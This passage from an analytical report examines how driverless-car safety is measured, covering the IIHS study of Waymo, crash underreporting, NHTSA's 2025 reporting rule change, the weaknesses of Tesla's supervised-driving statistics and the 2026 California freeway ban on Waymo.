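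Teoh and colleagues also reported which vehicle struck the other in two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's cars struck the vehicle ahead twice and were struck from behind 13 times. They struck other vehicles at a rate 91% below that of human drivers and were struck at a rate 40% lower, but the uncertainty interval for the 40% figure includes zero.

For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the IIHS study has both a lower benchmark and a lower count of Waymo's crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo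 weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. The IIHS count of Waymo's injury crashes is lower because it leaves out minor ones that people wouldn't report.

The 81% reduction is also based on only 14 Waymo crashes. In another 7 crashes, injuries were either unconfirmed or of unknown severity. If all 7 hurt someone, the reduction would be about 72%.

IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its study relied on Waymo's mileage figures. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the true figure for its own 82% reduction would be 80%. Teoh and colleagues accepted 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company because companies other than Waymo publish too little mileage data.

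### The crashes that people don't report

Differences in crash reporting distort these comparisons more than any other measurement problem. Until June 2025, NHTSA required driverless-car companies to report every crash that caused any damage. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it causes an injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the unreported share at about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes.

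An analyst who ignored this difference would conclude that Waymo's cars crash more often than human drivers. The 736 crashes included 372 involving Waymo cars without a human driver, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the recorded human rate of 4.06. The 68% reduction appears only after the researchers exclude 308 of those 372 crashes.

Suppose instead that the 64 accepted crashes are the right ones to count, and that police records contain only 60% of comparable human crashes. The true human rate is then 4.06 / 0.6, or 6.77 per million miles, and the reduction is 81% instead of 68%. But this may correct for underreporting twice, because the researchers had asked what a person would report and so may already have removed the kinds of crash that people tend not to report to the police.

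The bias can also run the other way, if the researchers rejected Waymo crashes that people would in fact have reported.

| Comparable human crashes in police records | Comparable Waymo crashes accepted | Waymo's true reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 60% | 100% | 81% |
| 100% | 60% | 47% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% |

Teoh and colleagues checked their choices by looking for signs of police involvement. They found signs in 68% of the crashes they had accepted with confidence, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of those they had rejected. They conclude that their method probably overstates how many driverless-car crashes reach the police. But 16% of the rejected crashes is about 92, which brings the total with signs of police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they accepted.

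If the same percentages apply to Waymo's cars without a human driver, police had some involvement in about 83 crashes, not 64, and the reduction would be 59%. This is a rough check, because police involvement doesn't always produce a crash record. At the recorded human rate, though, Waymo's cars would have had 203 comparable crashes, more than three times the 64 the researchers accepted.

Waymo's own comparison corrects for underreporting by assuming that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach police records. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% figure, a national estimate, may not fit its cities and that it can't easily put an uncertainty interval around it. The airbag comparison partly avoids this problem because it doesn't correct for unreported human crashes, and it still shows an 82% reduction.

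### A new reporting rule in June 2025

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must still report a driverless-car crash if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, deploys an airbag, leads to a vehicle being towed, or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist being struck. Other crashes now have to be reported only if at least one of these applies:

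- the damage is likely to exceed $1,000;
- the driverless car was the only vehicle involved;
- the driverless car struck another vehicle or an object.

The crashes no longer reported are mainly inexpensive bumps in which someone else hit the driverless car. Suppose a fleet has 100 minor crashes every 10 million miles, and 50 are of this kind. From June 2025 it reports only the other 50, so its mean distance between reported minor crashes doubles even though its cars drive exactly as before.

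NHTSA had good reasons for the change. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the order exists to find safety defects, and that "fender bender" reports seldom help find them. The agency also declined to collect mileage because it didn't design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Teoh and colleagues welcome the $1,000 threshold, which is closer to the rules for human drivers, but want companies to report their miles.

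Waymo (2025) said in its release notes that it had stopped comparing its rate of all crashes, including minor ones, with the human rate, noting that no human data follow the same lopsided reporting rule. An analyst could try to preserve the trend by removing newly exempt crashes from the older records, but this is difficult because many old reports describe the damage only vaguely, for example as "minor".

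Waymo expects no effect on its injury and airbag figures. That is clearly right for airbags and for injuries treated in hospital. But the order doesn't seem to require a report if another driver bumps a Waymo car, causes less than $1,000 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck that doesn't need hospital treatment. Such crashes are probably few, and Waymo may report them anyway. Still, front-to-rear crashes are its most common kind of injury crash, so researchers should check for a break in that series at June 2025.

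### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. Electrek reports that Tesla's figure for the average US driver is one every 660,000 miles, which makes the rate for Full Self-Driving 88% lower.

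This rate describes the software and the driver together. If the software alone would have a major collision every 50,000 miles and drivers prevented 99% of them, the recorded rate would be one every 5 million miles, a hundredth of the software's own rate. Drivers can also switch the system off before a difficult stretch of road, which keeps some of the riskiest miles out of its record.

Tesla counts a collision if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. A crash that happens ten seconds after the driver takes over from the system therefore falls within NHTSA's window but not Tesla's.

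In the same account, a major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. This definition can leave out many injury crashes, because a car can badly injure a pedestrian without setting off an airbag. In Waymo's data, its cars had more than ten injury crashes for every crash that deployed their own airbags.

The comparison group is also a problem. Tesla uses its own manually driven cars to help estimate how often the average US driver crashes on highways and on other roads, and how many minor collisions there are for each major one. It calls this fleet reasonably representative because it has over three million vehicles and some in every state. But even a large fleet can be unrepresentative, and Teslas differ from other cars in age, equipment and owners. *New Tesla FSD safety data*, by safety researcher Philip Koopman, points out that Tesla acknowledges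 its US average represents cars more than 12 years old.

The mix of roads also affects the figures, because major collisions are rarer per mile on highways than on city streets. EVWire lists Tesla's reductions in major collisions for 2025 as 45% on highways, 69% on arterial roads, 50% on urban roads and 40% on local streets. A like-for-like average of these can't exceed 69%, so the 88% figure must come from a difference in the mix of roads, the comparison group or the period.

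Tesla's baseline has also changed. Villpress reported an earlier comparison in which the average driver had a major collision every 505,000 miles. American drivers are unlikely to have improved by 31% that quickly, so Tesla probably changed its data or method.

Stating results as miles per collision makes differences in crash rates harder to judge. Waymo's page quotes an example from guidelines that its researchers wrote with IIHS and others. One system travels 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

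Tesla's *Article 39* page, which presents evidence for European regulators, reports 793,000 miles of test driving in eight countries without a collision "due to" the system's performance. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports only the claim that such collisions happen less than once every 265,000 miles. That is too little driving to show that the system has fewer major collisions than the average US driver, who has one every 660,000 miles by Tesla's estimate.

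NHTSA's crash records can't settle whether stated safety metrics reflect real safety. The agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page warns that makers of supervised systems may never learn of a crash unless the owner tells them. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data may therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars don't, even if its system is safer.

### Hazards without a crash

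On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a police vehicle holding back traffic. Waymo, which had already halted freeway rides in California once that year, then paused them across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

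The 82% reduction isn't evidence against the DMV's decision, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. A freeway crash rate might not have revealed the problem either, because a car can drive into a construction zone without hitting anything.

Suppose a car enters a closed construction zone once every 100,000 freeway miles, and one entry in 1,000 kills a worker. That is one death per 100 million miles. A fleet could easily drive 10 million miles without a death, but it would enter about 100 construction zones. Regulators who waited for the crash rate to rise would not act until someone had died. Unlike many near misses, these entries directly show a way the car could kill someone.

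Recalls can also identify a fault before it affects the crash rate. NHTSA tracks them separately from crash reports, so a crash rate doesn't show whether a company has had to correct a defect. A fleet with a low average crash rate can still have a serious defect if the defect matters only in rare conditions.

Waymo's crash rate also leaves out crashes that its cars may contribute to without making contact. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, NHTSA's order may require a report, but Waymo excludes the crash from its comparison. It does this to match police data, which don't count vehicles that made no contact. The exclusion applies to both driverless cars and human drivers, but it would hide a difference between them if driverless cars cause more of these crashes than people do.

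### Fewer injuries, but an uncertain effect on deaths

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile on surface streets. The estimated reduction depends on the benchmark and the reporting correction, but it is large in both Waymo's analysis and the IIHS study.

Part of the reduction comes from empty cars. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened with nobody inside. Only 6 of those 31 had a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. This benefits the public, since an empty car has no occupants to injure, but it doesn't show better driving. Empty cars can't explain the airbag result, because a Waymo car's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

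The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. It also gives little evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in these cities, or about other companies' cars.

Deaths are much harder to assess. IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with that same rate would have had a 33% chance of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles.

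Waymo's 271 million miles are now close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 for a fleet with no deaths. But Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately from its "serious injury or death" category, because it says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the human rate from the IIHS study, its cars would have been in about 6 fatal crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers would do at least as well as Waymo only about 0.25% of the time if none of Waymo's 3 recorded serious crashes was fatal, but about 15% of the time if all 3 were.

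The 95% reduction in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, but deaths may not fall by the same percentage. They may have different causes from serious injuries, as they did in the mines, and one rare software fault could cause several fatal crashes, which would be a large change in such a small total.
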